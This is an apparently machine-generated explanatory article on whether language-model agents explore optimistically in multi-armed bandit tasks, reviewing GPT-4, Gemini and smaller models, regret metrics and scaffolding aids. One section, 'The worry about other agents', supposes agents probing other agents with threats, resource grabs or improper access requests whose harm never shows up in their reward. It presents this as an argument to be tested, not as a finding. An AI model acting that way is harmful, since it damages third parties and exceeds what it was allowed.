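# Whether language-model agents explore in context, and how optimistically

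## Exploration and the three meanings of optimism

A language model becomes an agent when a program repeatedly prompts it for an action, carries out that action and adds the result to the prompt. The agent eventually has to choose between an action that has worked and one it knows little about. *Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and *exploration* means trying a less-known action to learn about it. An agent that only exploits may never find a much better option, while one that only explores never benefits from what it has learned.

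Since 2024, researchers have given language models small artificial versions of this choice to see whether and how they explore. The results matter for more than efficiency, because an agent that finds untested moves promising might try risky ones on the other agents it deals with. Assessing that worry first requires defining some terms, especially "optimism", which the literature uses for three different things.

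### The bandit problem

The standard test is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown odds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the problem with K arms and T rounds. In each round the agent picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent doesn't see what the other arms would have given, so it can learn about an arm only by pulling it. A website that picks a headline for each new visitor faces roughly this problem, as does a doctor who picks a treatment for each new patient.

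The usual score is *regret*, the reward that the agent loses by not always pulling the best arm:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm that the agent picked in round $t$. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5. An agent that pulls the worse arm in 30 rounds out of 100 has a regret of 3, whatever rewards it actually received. The benchmark of always pulling the best single arm makes sense as long as the arms don't change, but much less sense against an opponent who adapts.

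### Four rules for the same choice

An agent has pulled arm A 20 times and won 12 times, an average of 0.6. It has pulled arm B twice and won once, an average of 0.5. Which arm should it pull next?

The *greedy* rule picks the arm with the best average so far, which is A. This rule can settle permanently on a worse arm. Suppose two new arms win with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule starts by pulling each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm loses its first pull and the worse arm wins. The better arm then has an average of 0, while the worse arm's average will always stay above 0 because it has already won once. The greedy rule therefore never pulls the better arm again, so it never collects the evidence that could correct its mistake.

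*Epsilon-greedy* addresses this by picking an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise following the greedy rule. If ε is 0.1, arm B has a 5% chance of the next pull. A constant ε keeps the rate of exploration fixed, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t makes this growth logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in rounds adds about the same amount of regret. But their version requires some advance knowledge of how much the arms' average rewards differ, and it did badly in their simulations when poorly tuned.

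The other problem with random pulls is that they don't depend on what the agent already knows. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. An agent has tried two arms a thousand times each and is confident that they pay about 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried a third arm only a handful of times and expects 0.4 from it, with wide uncertainty. The third arm might be the best, but the second almost certainly isn't, so there is no point in testing the second further. Epsilon-greedy still divides its experiments evenly among the arms.

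The *upper confidence bound* rule, UCB, spends its experiments where the uncertainty is. In the version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1, the agent pulls each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest index:

$$\text{index} = \text{mean} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

The mean is the arm's average reward so far, t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more. After 22 pulls, ln t is about 3.09. For A the bonus is √(6.18/20), or about 0.56, and the index is about 1.16. For B the bonus is √(6.18/2), or about 1.76, and the index is about 2.26, so UCB1 picks B.

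UCB1 is more persistent than it looks. Suppose that in this example B now loses every time. After one loss its index is still about 1.78, against 1.16 for A. The rule pulls B five times in a row, losing each time, before A's index is higher. If B instead goes on winning about half the time, UCB1 keeps pulling it until B has had about 15 pulls in total. In a bandit this persistence does little harm, and it guarantees that regret grows only logarithmically. Auer and colleagues prove this without needing to know the gaps between the arms in advance.

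*Thompson sampling* goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the three-arm example of Russo and colleagues, it picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each arm is the best, given the evidence. The agent therefore almost never pulls the second arm but still tries the third, whose average is uncertain. For arms A and B, starting from a flat prior, B's draw is higher than A's about 37% of the time.

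| Rule | What uncertainty does to the choice | Next pull after 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Nothing | A |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Nothing, but some pulls are random | A 95%, B 5% |
| UCB1 | Adds a bonus to the less-tried arm | B |
| Thompson sampling | Widens the range of draws | A about 63%, B about 37% |

Researchers still describe exploration in terms of these rules. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) sorts exploration strategies into much the same families and adds one for schemes that drop an arm once it is clearly inferior.

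### Optimism as a bonus for uncertainty

Bandit theorists describe UCB as "optimism in the face of uncertainty". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the general recipe, which is to find the most favourable environment consistent with the data and do what would be best in it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as the estimated reward plus its uncertainty, and credits the idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985. Pulling an arm chosen this way is useful whether or not the arm is as good as hoped, because the agent either finds a good arm or shrinks the uncertainty bonus and moves on.

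The agent doesn't need optimistic beliefs to explore this way. UCB1 estimates arm B's average reward at 0.5, which matches the data exactly. It uses the index of 2.26 to choose which arm to try next, not to forecast the reward, which can't exceed 1.

No code shows which rule a person or language model follows, so researchers fit a rule to the choices. One common form, which *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* uses for human participants, values each option at its expected reward plus β times its uncertainty. The fitted β is the *uncertainty bonus*. If it is positive, the agent seeks uncertain options, and if it is negative, the agent avoids them. A second parameter, the temperature, measures how noisy the choices are. Psychologists call the pull towards uncertain options *directed exploration* and the noise *random exploration*. A positive bonus may be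 too small to change a given choice. If uncertainty is the standard deviation under a flat prior, β must exceed about 0.75 to change the choice above from A to B.

People show a positive bonus, at least in the laboratory. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, had 31 people choose repeatedly between two arms, each labelled safe (the same reward every time) or risky (varying rewards). When one arm was safe and the other risky, participants chose the risky one more often than its expected reward justified. The fitted weight on the difference in uncertainty was 0.175, with a standard error of 0.021, about as large as the weight on the difference in expected reward. The signs of random exploration were weaker. A fitted bonus does not show why people chose the risky arm, though. Tomov and colleagues note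 that directed exploration is close to risk-seeking, and a gambler who likes variance could produce the same weight without wanting to learn anything.

### Optimism as a belief

In everyday speech, an optimist is someone who expects things to turn out well. An *optimistic belief* in this sense is a probability estimate biased towards the good outcome.

Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014) isolated this kind of optimism in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*. They showed 51 people abstract patterns, each with its own hidden probability of reward. After seeing a pattern about four times, participants chose between it and a coloured square whose reward probability was displayed. People who scored high on a standard optimism questionnaire chose the pattern more often, as if they had started with a higher guess of its reward probability. The correlation between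 questionnaire score and inferred starting guess was 0.44. "Optimist" is a relative term here, since even the optimistic group's average starting guess was 0.47, slightly below even odds.

The participants got no feedback on these choices, so the optimists cannot have picked the pattern in order to explore. But an observer who saw only that they preferred an uncertain option to a known one might well have attributed this preference to an uncertainty bonus. The same mistake is possible in any experiment on language models that records choices without asking for estimates.

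The link with optimism disappeared when a new group of people saw each pattern about ten times, in blocks, as it should if optimism acts as a prior belief that gives way to evidence. When the patterns predicted losses instead of rewards, optimists and pessimists did about equally well, so expecting gains did not go with discounting losses.

### Optimism as a way of learning

The last meaning concerns what an agent does with news. *Optimistic updating* is learning more from results that are better than expected than from results that are worse. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* gives the usual formula. The agent holds an estimate Q and, after a reward r, computes the surprise δ = r − Q. It then changes its estimate:

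$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha_1 \delta \ \text{ if } \delta > 0, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha_2 \delta \ \text{ if } \delta \le 0$$

The updating is optimistic when $\alpha_1$ is larger than $\alpha_2$. For example, if an arm wins half the time and an agent has $\alpha_1$ = 0.3 and $\alpha_2$ = 0.1, the agent's estimate hovers around 0.75 instead of 0.5, because that is where the steps up and down cancel out. More experience does not correct this error, though it would correct an optimistic prior.

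It is not fully settled whether people learn this way. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that participants had higher learning rates for good surprises than for bad ones when they learned from options they had chosen, and the reverse for options they had passed over. This looks like a bias towards evidence that they chose correctly, which is narrower than a general bias towards good news. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* proposes another explanation of the bandit data, in which people lower their estimates of the value of options they did not choose and only appear to learn asymmetrically about the ones they did.

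### Why the three come apart

UCB1 adds a bonus for uncertainty, but it estimates each option's value as a plain average of the observed rewards, with no hopeful prior and equal weight on wins and losses. An agent can also start with a hopeful prior, learn equally from wins and losses, and choose greedily. This would be an idealised version of the optimists in the experiment by Stankevicius and colleagues, whose questionnaire scores did not correlate with their learning rates. A greedy agent can also learn at different rates from wins and losses while having a neutral prior and no uncertainty bonus.

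The different kinds of optimism can also occur together. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) simulate an agent whose belief that good outcomes are likely makes it update more on good news than on bad. Evidence for one kind of optimism is therefore some reason to look for the others, but it is no substitute for measuring them.

The effect of optimism on exploration depends on which arms the agent is optimistic about. An agent that expects high rewards from untried arms will explore them, even if it is greedy, until each has disappointed it. Optimism about the arm it is already pulling makes it stay there. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three arms win with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a greedy agent happens to try the worst one first and wins twice. Its estimate for that arm rises to 0.75 while the others remain at the neutral 0.5,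 so it pulls the worst arm again. As the estimate drifts towards the true 0.7, it stays above 0.5, and the agent sees no reason to switch. Optimistic updating can have the same effect without a lucky start, because it keeps the estimate high for whichever arm the agent keeps choosing. In the human data, participants with the stronger bias also performed worse specifically when the rewards reversed and they needed to switch.

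An agent can also be equally optimistic about every option. Adding 0.2 to every estimate doesn't change the ranking of the arms, so the agent picks the same arm as before. But if doing nothing has a known payoff, the added optimism can lead the agent to act when it otherwise wouldn't. Most bandit experiments don't include the option of doing nothing, which is a limitation because agents usually have it outside the laboratory.

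### What "in context" means

The bandit algorithms above keep their counts and averages in memory. A language model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which stay fixed in these experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) put the problem description and the history of play in the prompt. The model names an arm, a program draws the reward and adds a line to the history, and the next prompt includes the updated history. Everything the model has learned about the arms is in that history.

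*In-context exploration* is exploration under these conditions, unlike training-time exploration, in which a model samples varied actions while reinforcement learning changes its weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also distinguish deliberate exploration from noise. A language model has its own temperature setting, and at temperature 0 it gives the same answer to the same prompt, so random sampling cannot be why it tries a new arm.

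### The worry about other agents

Bandit theory allows for many failed experiments because a failed pull does little harm. Slivkins bounds rewards between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 on any pull. Pulling an arm doesn't change it, and regret counts only the agent's own losses. Clinical trials, one of the problems that gave rise to the field, fit this picture surprisingly well because the patient's outcome is the reward, so a harmful treatment lowers the algorithm's score.

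Arm B could also be a challenge to another agent, such as a threat in a negotiation, an attempt to take a shared resource, or a request for access that the other side ought to refuse. This is a form of *probing*, which means taking an untested action towards another agent or an outside system to see what happens. Suppose the agent has a safe and adequate way of doing its task and has never tried the challenge. An optimistic learner counts that lack of evidence in favour of the challenge. But here trying the action is itself harmful. If the threat starts a conflict, or the other agent loses something it cannot get back, the learner finds out only after the damage is done. The damage may not appear in its reward at all, and then it learns nothing from the harm. A learner like UCB1 would also not stop at one attempt, since in the example above it stopped only after five straight losses.

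Learning in context can make this worse. UCB1's guarantee that exploration tapers off assumes a learner that remembers. A model that loses its history at the end of a session treats the same challenge as untested in the next session, and a thousand copies running at once each treat it as untested too. Exploration may be moderate within each session and still never taper off in total.

That is the worry at its strongest, and it is an argument, not a finding. It needs four things to be true, and each is open to test:

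1. **The model explores in context.** A model that behaves like the greedy rule will leave the untested challenge alone, whatever its other faults.
2. **It explores optimistically.** An uncertainty bonus would be the most direct support. An optimistic belief helps the argument only if it attaches to the untested move, and, as above, it may work the other way. Optimistic updating would matter mostly after the first attempt, by making failures count for too little.
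3. **It does so towards other agents.** A button in a bandit cannot retaliate and has nothing to lose. A model that presses unfamiliar buttons freely may still hold back from someone who can be hurt or can hit back.
4. **The habit survives into deployment.** Deployed agents work under instructions and permissions, often on long tasks, and most have been through reinforcement learning that rewarded some habits and discouraged others. A tendency that shows up over a hundred rounds of button-pressing may not outlast all that.

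If any of these fails, the argument fails too, but agents could still do the harm in another way. An agent that threatens others because threats have worked before is exploiting what it has learned, so a lack of curiosity would not stop it.

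## The 2024 test of GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

In March 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the first of those four conditions, whether a language model explores in context at all. Later experiments have reused their bandit and scoring method. They tested models that are now outdated, namely OpenAI's June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, compressed to 4 bits per weight. None of the models had built-in reasoning, so any reasoning had to be prompted.

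### Five buttons, a hundred rounds

The prompt describes a room with five coloured buttons and states that the model has 100 rounds. One button pays out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, but the prompt discloses only that the probabilities are fixed and may differ. This is a fairly hard bandit. If an agent presses the best button and a worse one 20 times each, there is about a one in eight chance that the worse one pays out at least as often. The researchers also ran an easy version with four buttons, where the best pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25.

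The researchers varied the prompt in five ways. The story was about either pressing buttons or choosing advertisements for visitors to a website. The framing was neutral or included a hint to explore. The history was a raw list of past choices and rewards, or a summary giving each arm's count and average. The model named one arm, or it gave probabilities from which a program drew an arm. It answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. These options make 2⁵ = 32 prompt designs. For the designs that asked for a single arm, the researchers also tried temperatures of 0 and 1.

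The hint in the advertisement story is only a short paragraph on balancing exploration and exploitation. In the button story, it is just the prompt's opening words, "You are a bandit algorithm", and the prompt never mentions exploring.

GPT-3.5 was tested on all 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, with 20 runs of each on the hard bandit. GPT-4 was slower and about ten times as expensive, so it was tested on only ten combinations in the button story, with ten runs of each. A single run therefore changes a GPT-4 failure rate by ten percentage points. Even including shorter trials in the advertisement story, with three runs per setting, and a few longer runs, GPT-4 was tested on only half of the 32 prompt designs. This incomplete coverage matters for the paper's best-known result, that only one setting worked.

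### Why average reward misleads

The basic prompt uses the button story, neutral framing and raw history, and has GPT-4 choose one arm without reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale rewards so that 0 is the average reward from a worse button and 1 is the average reward from the best one. On this scale, GPT-4's median run with the basic prompt scored 0.63, against 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling. But in five of its ten runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

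Luck is part of the explanation. The difference between 0.63 and 0.47 is about three payouts in 100 rounds, while the standard deviation of a single run's total is about five. Ten runs are too few to average out that variation. The median is also unreliable here because GPT-4 settled on the best button very early in some runs and hardly pressed that button in the others. When the two groups are about the same size, the median can land in either. The greedy algorithm's median rose from 0.40 at 100 rounds to 0.60 at 200, about the same as Thompson sampling's 0.59, although greedy was still failing in almost half of its runs.

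The length of the game matters too, because exploration lowers reward early on and raises it later. After 100 rounds, Thompson sampling has not yet made up its early losses. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran the classical algorithms on the same five arms for longer, with 1,000 runs of each. After 200 rounds, Thompson sampling had averaged a reward of 0.512 per round and greedy 0.499, a gap too small for an experiment with ten runs to detect. After 500 rounds, the averages were 0.548 and 0.503.

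Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford one experiment of that length with GPT-4, using the basic prompt and 20 runs. In over 60% of these runs, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button, and this time its average reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small Qwen models trained on bandits. After training, the models had lower regret but more often abandoned the best arm too early.

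### Counting two kinds of failure

Long experiments were too expensive, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for signs of failure that appear within 100 rounds. Their *suffix failure frequency* at round t is the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best arm from round t to the end. They mostly report it for the second half of the run. An agent that has stopped picking the best arm gets no more evidence about it, so playing longer is unlikely to help.

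This measure is lenient towards agents that never explore. An agent that picks one button at random and never tries another will pick the best one in a fifth of its runs. Those runs count as successes, so its failure rate is about 80%, not 100%.

The *minimum-fraction statistic* catches the opposite fault. If $f_a(t)$ is the share of the first t rounds that went to arm a, the statistic is

$$\text{MinFrac}(t) = \text{mean over runs of } \min_a f_a(t)$$

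Multiplying the least-pressed button's share of presses by the number of buttons gives a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent pressed every button equally often. Random pressing gives about 0.75 after 100 rounds, because some buttons get fewer presses than others by chance. If the agent learns, the value should fall over the rounds as it presses the bad buttons less.

The table shows both measures for the hard bandit at 100 rounds, along with the greedy share, the share of rounds in which the agent picked an arm with the best average so far.

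| Setting | Suffix failures, second half | Scaled minimum fraction | Greedy share | Scaled median reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
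| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reasoning, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 49% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

Greedy's 48% failure rate comes mostly from the bad start described earlier. In about 35% of runs, the best button loses its first press while at least one other wins. GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed about as often as Greedy. Ten runs are enough to show that it behaved very differently from UCB, since an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing five times in ten runs. But they are too few to rank the failing prompts, so the difference between 50% and 60% in the table is not meaningful.

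With the basic prompt, the scaled minimum fraction was 0.03, which means that the least-pressed button got, on average, less than one press in 100 rounds. In at least three of the ten runs, then, GPT-4 never pressed some button, whereas even the greedy algorithm tries every button once. At least for this model and prompt, this is evidence against the worry that agents will try a move *because* it is untested, since GPT-4 left a button untested for 100 rounds when trying it would have sacrificed almost no reward.

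When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, never abandoning the best button but continuing to press the bad ones. With the hint, summary and reasoning, the least-pressed button still got about ten presses out of 100, compared with fewer than six under Thompson sampling. GPT-4's choices are usually described as "near-uniform", which is a little strong, since it picked the leading button in about half of the rounds and random choice would do so in about a fifth. A longer test with 200 rounds and 20 runs, using the neutral framing and no reasoning, gives better evidence of failure. In that test, the least-pressed button's share of presses stayed flat over time for GPT-4 but fell for UCB and Thompson sampling, and GPT-4 earned much less than either.

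### The setting that worked

One of the ten GPT-4 settings avoided both failures. It combined the button story, the hint, the per-arm summary, a single answer at temperature 0, and what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call *reinforced* chain of thought. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the request for it appeared only in the general instructions at the top of the prompt, so the researchers repeated the request at the end, just after the question about which button to press next.

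With this prompt GPT-4 changed buttons often, had no suffix failures, and looked much like Thompson sampling on every measure in the table. But ten runs without a suffix failure can't rule out a true failure rate as high as 26%, so the researchers ran the setting another 40 times, for 200 rounds each. They also ran an otherwise identical version with the raw history instead of the summary. The suffix failure rate was 3% with the summary and 12% with the raw history.

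Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude from this that the two versions behave in fundamentally different ways. The failure counts alone, one run against five, don't establish that, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five if the two prompts were equally good. The other measures are stronger evidence. With the raw history, GPT-4 stayed on the same button for longer stretches, and its scaled minimum fraction was 0.11 instead of 0.29. It also earned more, with a median of 0.65 against 0.54. The raw-history version resembles UCB (0.12 and 0.70) with an occasional disastrous run, while the summary version resembles a slightly slow Thompson sampling (0.23 and 0.59). If the game ended after 200 rounds, the raw history might be the better choice. The argument for the summary depends on what would happen in later rounds, and nobody ran the successful prompt past 200.

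It is also unclear which parts of the successful prompt are necessary. Reinforcing the request to reason seems to matter, because without the reinforcement GPT-4 failed in three runs out of ten and chose greedily 93% of the time instead of 69%. The hint's contribution is harder to judge, because no GPT-4 run used the successful prompt without it. Adding the hint to the basic prompt led to seven failures in ten runs instead of five, which is no detectable change.

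The model matters at least as much as the wording of the prompt. With the hint, the summary and a request to reason, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs and Llama 2 in all ten, and both picked the arm with the best average almost every time. Both made these greedy choices after writing out their reasoning, which they did without the reinforced request.

### Neither simply greedy nor simply random

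GPT-4 may fail in some settings because it is a greedy learner, and its results on the easy bandit fit this explanation. In the button story, most settings that asked for a single arm had a greedy share of 93% or more, and none had a suffix failure. In the advertisement story, three of the seven such settings stopped choosing the best arm in one of their three runs. This is also consistent with a greedy learner, since the greedy rule itself fails in 19% of runs on this bandit. GPT-4 seems to do well where the greedy rule does well. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern with two arms. GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' payout probabilities differed by 0.4 or more, and struggled when they differed by 0.2.

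The diagnosis does not hold on the hard bandit. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 picked the leading arm in only 52% of rounds, less often than either UCB or Thompson sampling. It also tended to stay on one arm for many rounds in a row, so it wasn't choosing at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that in most settings the model does something non-trivial but flawed.

In the button story, GPT-4's greedy share was between 46% and 78% when it saw a raw list and named a single arm. The share was between 88% and 99% when it saw a summary and named a single arm without reliably reasoning first. The pattern is less clear in the advertisement story, which had three runs per setting and shares from 23% to 91% with a raw list and from 68% to 99% with a summary. With the buttons, at least, GPT-4 could be almost perfectly greedy when it was given the averages. It was plausibly also trying to be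 greedy on the raw lists but misjudged which button was ahead, perhaps by counting badly or by giving too much weight to recent presses. In that case, its departures from the greedy rule were mistakes rather than exploration. The experiment can't settle this, because both exploration and mistakes lower the greedy share. Telling them apart requires fitting an uncertainty bonus, which these experiments did not estimate.

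The researchers also looked for the difference in single decisions. For each test, they generated 50 histories of 30 rounds, asked GPT-3.5 for only the next choice, and recorded how often it picked the leading arm and how often it picked the least-tried one. With a neutral summary and no reasoning, GPT-3.5 picked the leading arm between 82% and 94% of the time. With the hint and a raw list, it did so only about 20% of the time and often picked the least-tried arm. But in two other settings that failed in full runs, it picked both arms at rates within the range of UCB and Thompson sampling.

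UCB's rate of picking the least-tried arm varied too much to be a useful benchmark. It was 46% when the history came from random choices and 9% when the history came from UCB itself. Whether a choice is too greedy depends on what came before it, so an observer who sees one risky choice by an agent without the history has little basis for calling it exploration.

### Reruns on later models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, repeated the 100-round test on the same five arms with GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, using a prompt that asked for reasoning and probabilities. Given a plain history, GPT-4 again had no suffix failures and kept spreading its presses across the arms, with a scaled minimum fraction of 0.38. Park and colleagues classify this as a uniform-like failure, but there is no agreed threshold for that label, and the setting that Krishnamurthy and colleagues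 declared successful scored 0.33.

GPT-4o failed differently from GPT-4, settling on an arm sooner and sometimes choosing the wrong one. Its minimum fraction was only 0.09, and it had suffix failures in 20% of runs. Both models avoided both kinds of failure once Park and colleagues replaced the plain history with estimates reweighted by a standard technique to correct for how likely the agent was to pick each arm. As in the original experiment, GPT-4 did better after a program had processed the history.

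The most recent rerun, by Gurjar and colleagues, used two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt included the words "You are a bandit algorithm" and a summary for each button, but allowed no reasoning. At temperature 0, both models had suffix failures in 90% of 20 runs. At 500 rounds, Llama had pressed the best button in exactly 10% of rounds and had a regret of 90 out of a possible 100. The simplest explanation is that it pressed a single button throughout each run, and that button happened to be the best one in two runs. In that case, the summary in its prompt showed zero presses for every other button for hundreds of rounds.

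Raising the temperature to 1 hardly helped Llama, which still had an 85% failure rate. At 1.5 the failures disappeared and regret fell to about 35, below the greedy algorithm's 49. The added noise made Llama explore at random rather than deliberately, and it also produced more invalid answers.

Other tests of small models use different bandits, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *TextBandit* (2025) had models choose without reasoning and found that they too settled early on a first option. But the smallest Qwen3 model in the test, with 4 billion parameters, picked the best arm 89% of the time, while the 8-billion version did so 38% of the time. In preliminary runs for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), by contrast, two 8-billion models explored too little, and a 14-billion Qwen3 did about as well as a 32-billion one. Size may help, but these results are too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

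None of these reruns includes a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so the 50% failure rate from 2024 can't be used as an estimate for current agents. There is some reason to expect them to do better, since current frontier models typically reason before they answer, and more reliable reasoning came with fewer failures in GPT-4. But GPT-4o also reasoned, and it still lost the best button in a fifth of its runs when given only a plain history. The finding that has held up best is that results depend on how the history is presented to the model, and outside a bandit an agent's history is usually a long transcript rather than a summary of counts and averages.

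## Summaries, tools and algorithmic advice as aids to exploration

A *scaffold* is the program that runs a model as an agent. It writes the prompts, carries out the actions and keeps the records. GPT-4's one successful prompt in the 2024 test relied partly on the scaffold, which counted the presses and worked out each button's average. A scaffold can also calculate an uncertainty bonus and either show it to the model or use it to choose the action directly. An agent can therefore explore optimistically even if the model alone would not.

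### UCB's numbers in the prompt

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains from the advice of the UCB algorithm. The latest version, from 2025, covers four Google models: Gemma with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

The BanditBench test suite has 16 ordinary bandits with 5 or 20 arms, easy or hard odds, and two types of reward. It also has two *contextual* bandits, in which the best arm depends on information that the agent sees before each choice. In each round of these, the agent sees a new user's age, occupation, location and five numbers that represent the user's taste, then recommends one of 10 or 30 films.

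In the ordinary bandits, the prompt contains either the raw history, a summary with each arm's count and average, or a summary that also includes UCB's bonus for each arm. In the contextual bandits, a simple average is not much use because users differ. The scaffold instead runs *LinUCB*, which fits a linear regression for each arm and computes

$$\text{index}_a = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top (D_a^\top D_a + \lambda I)^{-1} x}$$

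Here $x$ is the list of numbers describing the current case, $\hat\theta_a$ holds the fitted coefficients for arm $a$, $D_a$ lists the past cases in which the agent chose that arm, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the regression. The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is the bonus, weighted by α, which is larger when the agent has rarely tried the arm on similar cases. The prompt shows the two terms separately, so a model could reproduce the algorithm by adding them and picking the arm with the highest total.

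Rewards from different bandits aren't comparable, so Nie and colleagues ran each agent 30 times per bandit and compared the agents in pairs. An agent wins a comparison if its reward is higher by a statistically significant margin, and its win-rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The win-rate measures how an agent ranks against the other agents tested, not how close it came to the best possible play.

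| Help given (win-rate, %) | Flash, ordinary | Pro, ordinary | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, raw history | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Counts and averages | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Estimates and UCB bonuses | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Example UCB runs, raw history | 27.5 | 39.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Example UCB runs, processed history | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
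| Fine-tuning on UCB runs, raw history | 65.6 | – | 28.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning on UCB runs, processed history | 28.3 | – | 89.3 | – |
| UCB or LinUCB playing alone | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

In the ordinary bandits, the counts and averages account for the whole improvement. Adding the bonuses left Pro's win-rate about the same and slightly lowered Flash's. The two Gemma models did worse with the bonuses than with the raw history. The bonuses may help more when there are many arms. On 20 arms, Flash rose from 21.9% with the raw history to 37.9% with the bonuses, but on five arms it fell from 33.6% to 26.6%.

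Neither Gemini model can have been consistently adding the two numbers, because then it would have done about as well as UCB. In the bandits with win-or-lose rewards, UCB's scaled minimum fraction fell from 82% after 100 rounds to 15% after 1,000, while the best arm's share of its pulls rose from 33% to 65%. For Flash with the bonuses in its prompt, the minimum fraction fell from 11.3% to 1.1%. It fell tenfold as the number of rounds grew tenfold, which is what happens when an agent stops pulling its least-used arms. The best arm's share of Flash's pulls rose only from 14% to 17%. Flash settled early, often on the wrong arm, even though its prompt included a number showing how uncertain each arm still was. So giving Flash an optimistic rule was not enough to make it act optimistically.

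The improvement was much larger in the contextual bandits, where Pro rose from 7.1% to 64.3%. But the scaffold there supplied a fitted regression along with the bonus, and Nie and colleagues did not test the regression estimate alone. Given how little the bonus added in the ordinary bandits, the regression probably accounts for most of the improvement. The regression was also unusually good, because the researchers built the rewards to be exactly linear in the users' taste numbers.

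### Learning from UCB's choices

Nie and colleagues also put five recorded UCB runs in the prompt as examples before the model began to play. The examples helped Flash with processed histories but not with raw ones. Pro got worse, and its contextual win-rate fell from 64.3% to 25.0%. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's own reasoning.

The other method was *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on narrower data. The researchers adjusted Flash's weights so that, given the history of a UCB run up to some round, it would predict UCB's next choice. UCB's choices change as evidence accumulates, so the model has to learn how the choice depends on the history instead of memorising one arm. Each ordinary training set contained 50 UCB runs, and each contextual one contained 200. The test bandits used different odds or users not in the training data.

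Fine-tuned Flash had a win-rate of 65.6% in the ordinary bandits, higher than the larger Pro reached with any kind of help. In the contextual bandits its win-rate was 89.3%, close to LinUCB's 96.4%. All the contextual figures are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that each is based on just 28 comparisons, and that Flash had 25 wins and LinUCB had 27. The training also carried over to harder problems. After training on easy bandits with five arms, Flash had a win-rate of 48.4% on hard ones with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for Flash with a summary but no fine-tuning.

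The best format for the training data is less clear. Raw histories worked far better in the ordinary bandits, but processed histories worked far better in the contextual bandits. Nie and colleagues suggest that raw sequences contain more for the model to learn from, but this doesn't explain why processed histories did better in the contextual bandits. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the processed histories in the ordinary bandits included UCB's bonuses or only counts and averages.

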